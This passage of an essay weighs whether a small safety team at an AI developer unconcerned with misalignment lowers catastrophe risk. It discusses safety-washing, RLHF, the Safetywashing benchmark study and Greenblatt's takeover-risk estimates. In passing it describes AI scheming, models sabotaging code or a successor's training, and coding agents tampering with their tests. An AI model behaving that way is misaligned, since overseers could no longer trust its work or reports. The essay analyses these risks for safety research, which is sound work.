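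It may not work that way for AI, though. People can picture recycled content and could accept it as a substitute for a law, whereas a safety team is only a promise that somebody is looking into the problem. Other experiments have found that support for legislation can rise when companies announce changes to their practices, though the effects vary with people's politics.

Americans also seem to distrust AI companies. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) surveyed 1,690 adults in June and found that 43% thought the rules AI companies propose are mainly designed to benefit the companies, while 9% thought they are mainly designed to protect the public. A third weren't sure. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that people trust the government twice as much as they trust Anthropic to judge whether a model is safe. AI Policy Institute's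 *The AI Safety Majority*, a poll by an advocacy group, found that 62% of voters prefer standards led by government and 24% prefer standards led by companies. None of these surveys included questions about safety teams. But if Anthropic, with all its safety researchers, can't persuade the public to leave safety to companies, ten people at a less careful company are unlikely to persuade them.

People who already worry about misalignment are probably the most likely to be misled. They know what a safety researcher does and may know some of the staff. They also include many of the engineers, donors and campaigners who might otherwise put pressure on the company. The evidence that they have been misled is a handful of complaints like the one about being placated. Nobody has measured how many engineers took a capabilities job because a safety team made the company seem respectable.

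### Misleading people without planning to

*Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (2026) defines ethics-washing as what happens when ethics becomes "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint", while product plans and release dates determine what the company does. This can happen even if everyone involved means well, though some accusations of safety-washing assume a plan in which executives who care nothing for safety hire a few researchers for show.

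*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) describes people in this position. The researchers interviewed 25 people who worked on ethics at technology companies and observed industry workshops and training. Colleagues mostly reacted well to the ethics workers' goals, but the workers met friction from several directions when they tried to act on them, and they personally bore much of the risk of trying. An outsider who heard only about the goals and how well colleagues received them would have thought the companies more careful than they were, though the ethics workers were not trying to deceive anyone.

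It is hard to believe that companies that profess concern hire safety staff as a plan to look safer. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) answers a related suspicion, that company leaders talk about extinction to promote their products or get rules that favour large firms. Alexander points out that Dario Amodei was debating the dangers of superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. Experts with nothing to sell are worried too. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe.

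Sincere leaders can still gain trust they don't deserve. Carlsmith gives an example in the footnotes to his announcement that he was joining Anthropic. Some early investors apparently believed that the company had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, and some of its public statements suggested that it was reluctant to. It later did advance the frontier. Carlsmith thinks the reluctance was genuine, because the company had held back somewhat to its own disadvantage, and he finds it plausible that this impression helped its reputation with investors and people concerned about safety. He sees a difference between breaking a promise and benefiting from a sincere reluctance that later gives way. That difference matters for judging Anthropic's character, though an engineer who joined because of the impression is in the same position either way.

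Alexander's evidence doesn't cover a developer whose leaders are unconcerned and never spent years warning about misalignment. Such leaders would have more reason to hire safety staff for show, since they see little other use for them, but they may not care enough about appearances to do so. Musk responded to criticism of xAI by saying safety was everyone's job, rather than presenting a safety team to reassure critics.

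### Saying how far you endorse your employer

Carlsmith accepts that taking a job at an AI company may signal "an inaccurate degree of endorsement" and so lead people to trust it too much. He thinks some of this is unavoidable, and wrote his announcement partly to correct it. He does think better of Anthropic's attitude to safety than of some competitors', so he doesn't deny that his choice carries some information.

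He then lists what he doesn't endorse. He believes he is substantially more worried about misalignment than the typical person at Anthropic, including its leaders, and he might push harder for regulation. He says that everyone who works at Anthropic should face the chance that the company will help cause human extinction, and that nobody, including the company, has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He won't feel obliged to defend Anthropic, or to speak up every time he disagrees with it.

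Before joining, he also negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic must approve anything he writes specifically about his work there. On other subjects, including AI, he can write freely if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally updated. He expects that confidential information, social pressure and lack of time will still get in the way. If he can't write roughly what he wants to, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave.

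These terms are generous. They let Carlsmith say that AI may destroy humanity, but he needs permission to tell outsiders what they would most like to know, such as whether Anthropic listened to him last month. His correction also reaches fewer people than the original signal, because fewer people read a long essay than hear that a well-known philosopher of AI risk has joined the company.

Other Anthropic employees have been just as blunt. When Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, publicly agreed with him. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Hubinger's estimate that the chance of AI killing all humans is "greater than 10 percent within the next decade". He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get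 one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers only have methods that can "nudge AIs towards better behavior". He said that more senior employees tend to be more worried.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so these statements were inconvenient. Anyone who had assumed that the company's safety researchers had the problem under control could now read that they didn't. Such candour may also improve Anthropic's reputation for honesty, which is fair as long as people don't conclude that an honest company must be a safe one.

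### Whether an unconcerned developer would allow it

Hubinger's warning broadly matched what Anthropic's chief executive had been saying for years. At an unconcerned developer, a researcher who gave the same warning would be contradicting the leadership. A safety researcher at Mistral who put the risk of extinction above 10% would be publicly endorsing what Mensch calls a distraction tactic.

The best evidence that such a company might put up with this comes from Meta. According to Nolan, senior researchers there signed the July petition that Zuckerberg attacked, but so did hundreds of people from other companies. A researcher who wrote alone that Meta had no plan for controlling its own models would be taking a larger risk. Devin Kim alleges that he lost his job at xAI over a presentation meant only for the company's leaders.

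Shlegeris's plan makes it even harder for staff to correct the impression they give. His ten people keep their jobs by being less trouble to retain than to fire, and saying publicly that their employer might kill everyone would make them much more trouble to retain. Carlsmith had other good options and could set terms before he accepted the job, but people with little bargaining power may have to choose between installing safeguards and speaking frankly in public.

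The safety staff's silence does little harm if hardly anyone knows they are there, but it becomes dangerous if the company advertises them while they cannot respond publicly. An executive might truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that a dedicated team monitors the company's models for misalignment, but leave out that the team has no say over releases and has never seen the most advanced project.

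### Whether anyone would notice ten people

Small safety teams can become known. In 2017, OpenAI's consisted of Amodei and Paul Christiano, with a third person about to join. Amodei described it on a podcast, but to listeners who were already interested. xAI's team seems to have earned the company no credit, and the press mentioned its size mainly to show how small it was.

A team of ten would be more impressive than that, though journalists would probably compare it with the roughly 200 safety staff at OpenAI. It would make the company seem much more legitimate only if the company publicised it or its members were already famous. One researcher of Bengio's standing could do more for an unconcerned developer's reputation than nine unknown engineers who installed all the monitors.

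Suppose, using invented numbers, that the ten lower the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and that strict regulation would lower it by 10. The team would do more harm than good only if it made regulation more than 20 percentage points less likely, and ten obscure people could hardly have that much effect on a national law. But if their safeguards lower the probability of catastrophe by only 0.1 points, making regulation 1 point less likely would cancel the benefit, which is much easier to imagine. The objection is therefore strongest against well-known teams that achieve very little.

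### How a team could earn the trust

A commenter on *beware safety washing* objected that the accusation is too easy to make. We can measure a company's carbon emissions, but researchers disagree about how to make AI safe, so people could accuse anyone who favours a different approach of "safety-washing". One way to avoid this problem is to ask what a team can do, rather than whether its research is the right kind.

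Outsiders would learn most from knowing whether the team has ever changed a decision that mattered to the company. OpenAI could point to the model it cancelled in September 2026. For a team that only monitors internal systems, the equivalent would be a case where it found a problem and managers stopped the work until someone fixed it. It would also help to know which models the team can inspect and how much computing power it gets, but most companies won't even tell the institute how many safety staff they have.

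Outsiders also need a way to check the answers. The forum post suggests external standards but warns that companies may game them. Another commenter, who had studied the Fair Trade movement, thought that large companies' involvement had weakened its standards and led to many weak certificates. An assessor the company can't overrule is therefore more useful than a certificate the industry designed for itself. OpenAI's agreements with METR and other assessors partly provide such a check, since the assessors publish independently, though within limits OpenAI has set.

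A small team at an unconcerned developer would fail most of these tests, and its members might not be free to admit it. They can still decline to appear in recruitment videos, and they can ask the company to describe their job narrowly. A recruit or an official would get a fairly accurate idea of what the company is doing from "Ten people check the logs of our internal coding agents," but not from "we have a world-class safety team."

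## Whether their work speeds up AI capabilities or hides warning signs

Safety staff unknown outside the company can't mislead the public, but their work could still do harm. Halberstadt describes two ways this might happen, though he doesn't think either is a reason to turn down an alignment job. A company has to make a model behave before releasing it, so the main effect of safety work may be an earlier release. The work may also prevent a warning shot, a visible but non-catastrophic AI failure that could have moved the public or governments to act. A former Anthropic employee has since described another danger, that people who care about safety talk themselves into racing.

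Halberstadt is writing about prosaic alignment, which means getting AI models to behave by using methods much like those that already train them, without waiting for a new theory. Critics doubt that these methods will work on a superintelligence. If the critics are right, the methods may make today's models more useful without making later ones any safer.

### A safety method that customers liked

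The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A language model first learns to predict the next word on web pages, which is a different task from doing what a user wants. RLHF trains it further, towards responses that people prefer. In a project of OpenAI's alignment team, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied it to OpenAI's GPT-3 in three steps:

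1. They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good responses, and trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This took about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked different responses to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict which response they would prefer.
3. GPT-3 then responded to about 31,000 prompts, and reinforcement learning adjusted it towards responses that the reward model scored highly.

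They called the result InstructGPT. The contractors preferred its responses to those of a GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 was given some worked examples. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, to a GPT-3 with 175 billion.

Some of the improvement was in safety. On tasks that required sticking to a given text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It also produced about a quarter fewer toxic responses than GPT-3 when told to be respectful. But it was more toxic than GPT-3 when told to be as biased as possible, because it was better at following all kinds of instructions.

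The small InstructGPT had no more knowledge than the large GPT-3, but it was better at applying what it had to the tasks customers requested, which matters a great deal to a company selling a product. Training even the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that GPT-3 had needed. Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, at least for their customers' tasks, OpenAI would get more for its money by investing in alignment than by training larger models.

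They thought the low cost was good for safety as well. Companies may refuse to use a safety method that makes a model worse at other things, a loss researchers call an alignment tax. InstructGPT got worse at some standard tests, but mixing some of the original training text back in removed most of the loss. Shlegeris wants his ten to use cheap methods for much the same reason. However, some safeguards, like RLHF, are easy to adopt because they give the company a better product that customers will pay for, while others, like a monitor that reads logs, are easy to adopt only because nobody notices them.

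### How much time RLHF cost

Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI and co-wrote the InstructGPT paper. Two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he defended his decision to do that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023). One commenter on the post disagreed at length, saying they thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. In the commenter's view, ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, because it set off a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's value.

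Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved a lot, and that training it on good sample conversations would have had a very similar effect. He thought people had underestimated what language models could do and would have found out when GPT-4 appeared, if not before. He also doubted that nobody else would have used RLHF. The critic pointed out that Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, was the only other company focused on capabilities that had set it up.

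Christiano and the critic disagreed less once they estimated the effect in weeks. The critic guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was $200 billion to $500 billion, which made $10 billion an increase of 2 to 5%, a size Christiano could accept. Christiano estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive one to four weeks later if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. The critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks, because this money would go more directly towards AGI than most AI investment, and because there was a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race enormously. The critic credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect, so RLHF's share would be at least four to eight weeks.

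Nobody can check these guesses, and another reader thought the investment figures were much too high. An estimate in weeks also leaves out another of the critic's worries, that ChatGPT had drawn in Microsoft and Google. The critic considered them less careful than the companies then in the lead, and thought AI might be harder to regulate with both of them racing.

The best evidence about RLHF would come from two models that differed only in whether they had been trained with it. OpenAI had released a pair close to this, in which only the later model had gone through reinforcement learning. Christiano had seen comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. A reader in another copy of the discussion had found the earlier model unimpressive at dialogue and ChatGPT clearly better, but others noted that OpenAI might have trained the two on different data. The critic's example was Microsoft's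 Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which behaved so aggressively in early 2023 that the critic called it "economically unviable". Sydney had apparently not been trained with RLHF. If so, the method was worth a lot commercially, but this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained it. Sydney could also search the web, and users were planting pages for it to find.

Another objection was that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by advancing capabilities. He replied that most research matters because it makes something happen sooner or in a different way, even if somebody else would have done it eventually. If the work did speed up capabilities, he said, that harm should be weighed against the benefits, as with almost anything else people do.

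Replaceability, the degree to which someone else would otherwise do the same work, therefore reduces the work's benefits as well as its harm. Christiano admitted that some of the benefits he had hoped for came late. He had expected more ambitious safety methods that built on RLHF to start working on fairly small models, but he was off by a factor of about a hundred. He thought the most convincing case against his work was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that worked better at small scale.

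The two sides disagreed over only a matter of weeks, even for the most successful product that alignment research has contributed to. Ten people at an unconcerned developer today are unlikely to find anything comparable, because every large company already knows how to train a model to follow instructions. But they could still save their own company some time. If it is trying to catch up with more careful competitors, saving time would reduce those competitors' lead, which Alexander's fallback depends on.

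### When a safety score measures capabilities

It isn't always obvious whether research makes models safer or just more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. It tested whether a model that does well on a safety benchmark is safer in some distinct way or merely more capable.

They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of capabilities, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the results in a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. They then found the single weighted combination of the tests on which the models differed most. This is the first principal component, *PC*₁, and a model's capabilities score is its row of results multiplied by those weights:

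capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · *PC*₁)ᵢ

This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation in the models' results. Finally, they ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the order is identical, and −100% means it is reversed, so the most capable model scores as the least safe. Capabilities tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. A safety benchmark that correlates that strongly with capabilities is hard to tell apart from a capabilities test.

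| What a good score requires | Benchmark | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding long texts, used in research on overseeing AI | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Recognising what is morally wrong | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Not repeating common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Conversation that people would prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
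| Behaving ethically in text-based games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely measured capabilities. A company could therefore raise these scores by training a larger model and announce the gain as progress on safety. More capable models were better at recognising what is wrong, but they also flattered users more and answered more questions about weapons correctly.

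How researchers choose to measure a property can make a large difference. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy on a test of general knowledge, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 20.1%. If *c* is how confident the model is and *p* is how often it is right at that level of confidence, the Brier score is the average of

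(*p* − *c*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

and lower is better. The first term measures calibration. The second falls as the model gets more accurate, provided it is right more than half the time. Take a model that is always 60% sure and right 60% of the time, and another that is always 90% sure and right 90% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first has a Brier score of 0.24 and the second 0.09. Someone who compared only these scores would think the second model was much more honest about its uncertainty, when it simply knows more.

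The study shows that more capable models get higher safety scores on many tests, but not that working to raise those scores makes models more capable. To find that out, researchers would have to apply a safety method to one model and test its capabilities before and after, as Ouyang and colleagues did with InstructGPT. A low correlation with capabilities also doesn't prove that a safety benchmark is good. The correlations change as models improve. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the best language models of its day, may once have measured something distinct from capabilities, but by 2024 its correlation with them was 81.5%. The models in the study are now well out of date, so the exact figures may be too.

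The study did not cover monitoring or the detection of hidden behaviour, because neither had well-established benchmarks. That leaves out most of what Shlegeris wants his ten people to do. But its results suggest that they should avoid problems that shrink whenever the company trains a larger model, since it will train one anyway, and work on those that remain or get worse.

### Whether fixing failures hides the danger

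Suppose a company's model keeps deceiving users in small ways. Safety staff train it until the deception stops, but the cause remains. Customers, journalists and politicians see a well-behaved product and feel less need for caution. The company then builds a more capable model by the same method, and this one deceives people only when the stakes are high. On this account, the world would have been safer if the early failures had continued until they alarmed people.

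Failures can prompt restraint. The Hugging Face break-in prompted the employees' petition, and a later incident led OpenAI to pause its training in September. If someone had prevented the break-in, the petition might have had far fewer signatures.

In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated whether alignment work is worth doing on these terms. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were satisfied, and each persuaded the other on many points. Barlark's *Two Authors Debated Alignment Versus Slowdown and Then Agreed on Several Points* (2026), an irreverent summary written by an AI, says they considered whether some alignment work does more harm than good by hiding evidence of misalignment. One response was that delaying the work until the last minute so that warning shots can happen is dangerous, because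 nobody knows when the last minute will be or whether the next failure will be small enough to learn from.

Barlark lists working on both alignment and a slowdown as their conclusion. Herd was firmer in a comment the next day. He found the arguments against prosaic alignment emotionally appealing but thought they didn't hold up under serious analysis. He said he had never seen anyone weigh the benefits against the harms at length and conclude that independent alignment research should stop.

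He was commenting on Halberstadt's *Why I support prosaic alignment* (2026), which calls it naive to think that companies would slow down if they couldn't get their models to behave. Halberstadt argues that there is too much money in releasing models, so without regulation companies would find "cheap tricks" that seem to work and then fail disastrously in situations unlike those in training. Visible failures would disappear with or without good alignment research, but the research at least gives some chance that the fix is real.

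Halberstadt shares the critics' doubt that today's methods will work on a superintelligence that has improved itself. But AI has now proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to do for more than a century, with only prosaic alignment and without causing much harm. If there is no pause, he expects people to survive only if a descendant of today's models solves alignment for them. Prosaic methods have to keep that model from doing anything terrible before then, and make it reasonable to trust its solution after checking it. A commenter, Ashe Vazquez Nuñez, asked what would follow if existing prosaic alignment were already a set of superficial tricks. Halberstadt said his argument would be moot if good and bad techniques made no difference to how safe a model was, but he thought that was blatantly false. He would support the work even if it only took a model from 90% safe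 to 99%.

OpenAI is a partial counterexample to Halberstadt's claim about companies. It cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra rather than look for a trick to pass the alignment tests. But the next version came out in November, so the failure delayed it by only weeks. An unconcerned developer would be more likely to behave as Halberstadt expects. Its product staff would train away whatever annoyed customers, with or without a safety team, and would have no reason to ask what had caused it.

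The objection is therefore strongest against safety staff who do that kind of repair themselves, and weaker against those who look for misbehaviour nobody else would notice. The break-in became public because another company was the victim. A model secretly tampering with its successor's training would have no outside victim, and without a monitor there would be no warning.

Still, a monitor only warns the people who see its results. At an unconcerned developer, the ten safety staff might catch a model sabotaging code, stop it and report it to a manager who keeps it confidential. They would have prevented some damage, but perhaps also an incident that would have alarmed a government. They can't responsibly let sabotage continue in the hope that it becomes public, because they can't tell in advance how far it will go. But they can keep good records and avoid retraining the model just to pass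 their tests, so that the evidence still exists if an investigator or a more receptive manager asks for it.

### When safety becomes a reason to race

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024 to help train models to use computers, and later led a team that built tools for its researchers. He left in the late summer of 2026, partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. His *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how he thinks sincere concern can lead a company to race.

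He accepts that Anthropic's founders wanted the people building AGI to understand its dangers and make sacrifices to avoid them. But if you believe your company is more likely than its competitors to do good, you have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify giving up a safety principle that might slow the company down. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress. By his account, it now sees progress towards self-improving AI as desirable, and competition has also led it to drop its pause pledge.

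This also gives the company a reason to think badly of its competitors, because racing against them is harder to justify the more it trusts them. The same applies to individual employees who think of themselves as altruists. Zarkesh found it deeply unsettling to think that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and he didn't see how much motivated reasoning he had been doing until he left. He thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors and of China has held back cooperation, and he worries that it will find good-sounding objections to any agreed way of slowing down.

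He also credits the company with publishing useful alignment research, delaying its next large training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He doesn't ask it to close, and he thinks it is now in an extraordinary position to do good if it questions the beliefs that got it there.

His letter is one person's account, and ordinary commercial pressure could explain much of the same history. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, does give the kind of reason Zarkesh describes. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes his view that a pause is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. Eli Lifland, of the AI Futures Project, would instead pause as soon as possible to gain time for an international agreement, but if China seemed determined to race regardless,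 he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. Even someone who wants to stop now cares who is ahead, so the belief that a lead matters isn't just an excuse, but it is dangerous because it can justify almost any amount of speed.

Leaders who give little weight to misalignment don't need this justification, since they would race anyway. The ten safety staff at such a company could still fall for a smaller version of it. They might decide that they need influence to reduce the risk, that being useful would earn it, and that they should therefore spend this quarter improving the product. The forecasting model that a commenter proposed as a way to win more computing power could be the first such project. Each project might be sensible, but after a few years the team could be doing mostly capabilities work.

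### Would product staff have done it anyway?

Safety staff speed up a company only if they remove something that was holding it up, and only by how much sooner they remove it than someone else would have. Suppose an unreliable coding agent is delaying a release. If the safety team fixes it in March and product staff would have fixed it in May, the release comes two months early. If the team instead builds a monitor for sabotage, the release date stays the same because the release didn't depend on it, even though product staff might never have built one.

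Safety staff are less likely to speed up an unconcerned developer than a careful one. A careful company may refuse to release a model, or to let it work unsupervised, until certain safeguards are ready, so anyone who finishes them sooner speeds the company up. An unconcerned developer would have gone ahead regardless, so the safeguards lower the risk without speeding up the company. Staff can still speed it up by doing work that it wants for its own reasons.

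Sorted by how much they help the product, the main kinds of safety work come out roughly like this:

| Type of work | Help to the product | Would product staff do it anyway? |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model to follow instructions | Large | Yes, and soon |
| Stopping a model from cheating on its tasks | Large | Yes, where customers or engineers notice |
| Making a model resist jailbreaks | Moderate | Yes, if failures embarrass the company |
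| Securing the systems a model runs on | Small | Partly, to keep out thieves |
| Monitoring internal agents for sabotage | Small | Probably not |
| Testing whether a model is scheming | Very small | No |

Work on cheating is the hardest to classify as safety or capabilities work. A coding agent that tampers with its tests wastes engineers' time, so the company will fund work to reduce the tampering, and a team that succeeds makes the agent more valuable. But people also fear that more capable systems will earn rewards by the wrong means. The ten could leave the common cases to product staff and study the ones that persist after the obvious fixes.

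Even the work in the bottom row carries some risk. To study how a model might turn against its overseers, some researchers deliberately train one that does. A commenter on Christiano's post thought the most realistic demonstrations would advance capabilities, because they would need the same abilities that would make a future system deadly. A small team with little computing power probably couldn't get far enough for this to matter much.

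How soon product staff would do the work in the upper rows depends on how good they are. Halberstadt expects any replacement to be equally talented, but a commenter who knew people in alignment jobs said that some posts stay empty or go to noticeably weaker candidates. Halberstadt replied that, given the pay and prestige, one applicant is unlikely to be much better than the next. This argument is more convincing for Anthropic or Google DeepMind than for a company that safety researchers avoid. At such a company, an excellent researcher who agreed to work on reliability might be hard to replace and could speed the company up by more than a week or two.

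Such a person would do the least harm on work in the lower half of the table, but managers would have the most reason to move them to work in the upper half. If the person announces red lines before starting, as Halberstadt advises, one could be a limit on the time they will spend making the model better for customers.

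## How much risk one more safety employee removes

A limit on product work keeps a safety employee from doing much harm, but whether the job is worth taking depends on how much adding one more person or team lowers the probability of catastrophe. Nobody has measured this marginal risk reduction at any AI company. A few people have estimated how likely AI is to take over in various circumstances, including some in which a small safety team is almost the only protection.

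### Greenblatt's estimates

In October 2025, Greenblatt estimated how likely each of his five plans was and how likely misaligned AI would be to take over under each. He put the takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, which involves strong international cooperation, and at 75% under Plan E, in which almost no one is working on the problem. Multiplying a plan's probability by its takeover risk gives its contribution to the overall risk.

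| Plan | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under the plan | Contribution to overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 7% | 0.35 points |
| B | 10% | 13% | 1.30 points |
| C | 25% | 20% | 5.00 points |
| D | 45% | 45% | 20.25 points |
| E | 15% | 75% | 11.25 points |
| Total | 100% | | 38.15 points |

Plans D and E account for 31.5 of the 38.15 points of risk, more than four-fifths of the total. Plan D contributes more than Plan E because Greenblatt thinks it is three times as likely.

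The table also gives a rough idea of how much different improvements would reduce the overall risk. Making every company heading for Plan E as safe as one under Plan D would lower it by 15% of 30 percentage points, or 4.5 points. Turning every case of Plan D into Plan C would remove 45% of 25 points, or 11.25. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a tenth, from 45% to 40.5%, would remove about 2 points, even if no one in charge changed their mind.

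These numbers are one person's judgements, and the decimals come from multiplying them. Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that Greenblatt was the second most accurate of 413 entrants in a forecasting contest about AI in 2025. But organisers can check the answers to contest questions, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI takeovers.

### Later and rival estimates

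Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, with five others. It uses the same letters for slightly different plans. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) gives the accompanying estimates, most of which come from a comparison by Eli Lifland. Plan D now means that companies race at nearly full speed while AI automates its own improvement, and spend at least 1% of their resources on safety. If they spend less than 1%, it is Plan E.

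Greenblatt still puts the takeover risk at about 45% under Plan D and 20% under Plan C. He now gives Plan D a 28% chance of happening, down from 45%, but the new list has more options, so some of the drop may come from how the options are divided.

Two of his co-authors are much more pessimistic about Plan D. Since no risk can exceed 100%, the last column below subtracts each Plan D risk estimate from 100% to show the most by which Plan E could be worse.

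| Forecaster | Probability of Plan D | Takeover risk under Plan D | Largest possible gap between D and E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | 28% | 45% | 55 points |
| Lifland | 25% | 75% | 25 points |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | 30% | 90% | 10 points |

The more dangerous someone thinks Plan D is, the less they can expect a small team to reduce the risk by turning Plan E into Plan D. If Kokotajlo is right, the team could at best reduce a near-certain catastrophe to a 90% chance of one. Moving from Plan D to Plan C would lower the risk by about 20 percentage points on his estimates, at least twice as much.

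His reasons, given in an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, are that developers can't rely on testing to expose a scheming AI and that working out how to align a superintelligence would probably take more than a year. Plan D allows about a year between the automation of coding and an AI capable of taking over. Ten people could hardly finish the research in that time, though they might catch a less capable model that hides its aims badly.

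Lifland said he was "very much not confident" in his exact figures. His version of Plan D also includes about 200 researcher-years of safety work, or about 200 people working for a year, which is far more than Shlegeris's ten could do. If Rohin Shah is right that ten worried employees would get 0.3% of the computing power, their company might fall below the 1% line and count as Plan E. Greenblatt's 2025 definition of Plan D, a small team with little backing, fits the ten better.

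### Why the gap is not the team's effect

In Greenblatt's 2025 figures, the risk is 30 points lower under Plan D than under Plan E. The small safety team is the most visible difference between the two plans, but it may not account for all 30 points, because a company that tolerates such a team probably differs in other ways from one that doesn't. Its leaders may be slightly more willing to hear bad news, its engineers may keep better records of what their AI systems do, and its security may be tighter. Any of these would lower the risk even if the team did nothing.

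If AI companies with larger safety teams have fewer accidents, that might be partly because those companies are more careful in other ways. Similarly, houses with smoke alarms probably burn down less often, but one reason is that people who buy alarms also remember to turn off the stove. To measure how much the alarms help, you would have to install them in houses chosen at random, and nobody can assign safety teams to AI companies that way.

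If removing the ten-person safety team from a company under Plan D, with nothing else changed, raised the risk from 45% to 55%, the team would account for 10 of the 30 percentage points between Plan D and Plan E. The company's other habits would account for the remaining 20. The same ten people might have little effect at a company under Plan E, because managers there might refuse them access to the records and dismiss them within a month, leaving the risk close to 75%.

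The estimates also describe the state of the world under each plan, while a team works at only one company. Imagine three careless companies, each with a 75% chance of losing control of its AI, and assume that their failures are independent. The chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − 0.25³ = 98.4%

If a team lowers the risk at one company to 45%, this becomes

1 − (0.25² × 0.55) = 96.6%

A 30-point improvement at the company has made the world less than 2 points safer. The gain would be larger if careful companies could contain a rogue AI, as Karnofsky hopes, or if one careless company were so far ahead that only its AI mattered.

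The 30 points could underestimate the effect of an exceptional team, though, because the figure is an average across the good and useless teams that Plan D covers.

### A worked example

The value of one job can still be worked out roughly, as long as nobody mistakes the answer for a measurement. In percentage points of catastrophe risk, the net benefit of taking it is

(*q* × *m* × *g*) / *n* − *h* − *b*

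where

- *q* is the chance that this company's AI is decisive, meaning that a catastrophe happens if this AI goes wrong and not otherwise;
- *m* is the chance that the team moves the company from Plan E to Plan D;
- *g* is the part of the 30-point gap that the team itself causes;
- *n* is the number of people on the team;
- *h* is the harm each person does by speeding up capabilities or by making the company look safer than it is;
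- *b* is the good the person would do in their next best job.

All the inputs below are invented. The hopeful ones describe an able team at a company with a fair chance of leading the field, while the doubtful ones describe a team with little access at one of several similar companies. The last column gives the value of each input that would bring the hopeful case to zero if the other inputs stayed the same.

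| Input | Hopeful | Doubtful | Hopeful case reaches zero at |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q*, company's AI is decisive | 30% | 10% | 6% |
| *m*, team moves company from E to D | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| *g*, part of the gap the team causes | 20 points | 3 points | 4 points |
| *n*, team size | 10 | 10 | 50 |
| *h*, harm per person | 0.01 points | 0.03 points | 0.25 points |
| *b*, next best job | 0.05 points | 0.10 points | 0.29 points |
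| **Net benefit per person** | **+0.24 points** | **−0.12 points** | **0** |

In the hopeful case, the team lowers the risk by 0.30 × 0.50 × 20 = 3 points, or 0.30 per person. Subtracting 0.01 for harm and 0.05 for the other job leaves 0.24. In the doubtful case, the team lowers the risk by only 0.06 points, or 0.006 per person, and subtracting 0.13 leaves a loss of about 0.12.

If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, reducing its probability by 0.24 percentage points would save nearly 20 million lives on average, and the loss in the doubtful case would be about 10 million. People who accept this kind of arithmetic therefore take such small probabilities seriously, and they should take the chance that another safety employee would increase the risk equally seriously.

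Of the doubtful inputs, only *g* can turn the hopeful case negative by itself. If the team causes just 3 of the 30 points, each person contributes 0.045 and would do slightly more good elsewhere. *g* has this effect partly because it has the widest range in the table. That range is fair because Greenblatt's figures give the size of the gap but not how much of it a team causes, and Kokotajlo's would limit the whole gap to 10 points.

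Milder doubts can together have the same effect, because the inputs multiply. If *q* is 10% and *m* is 20%, each person contributes only 0.04 points even if the team causes 20 points of the gap, and the result is again just below zero. So someone can find every step of the case for staying fairly plausible and still be wrong to take the job.

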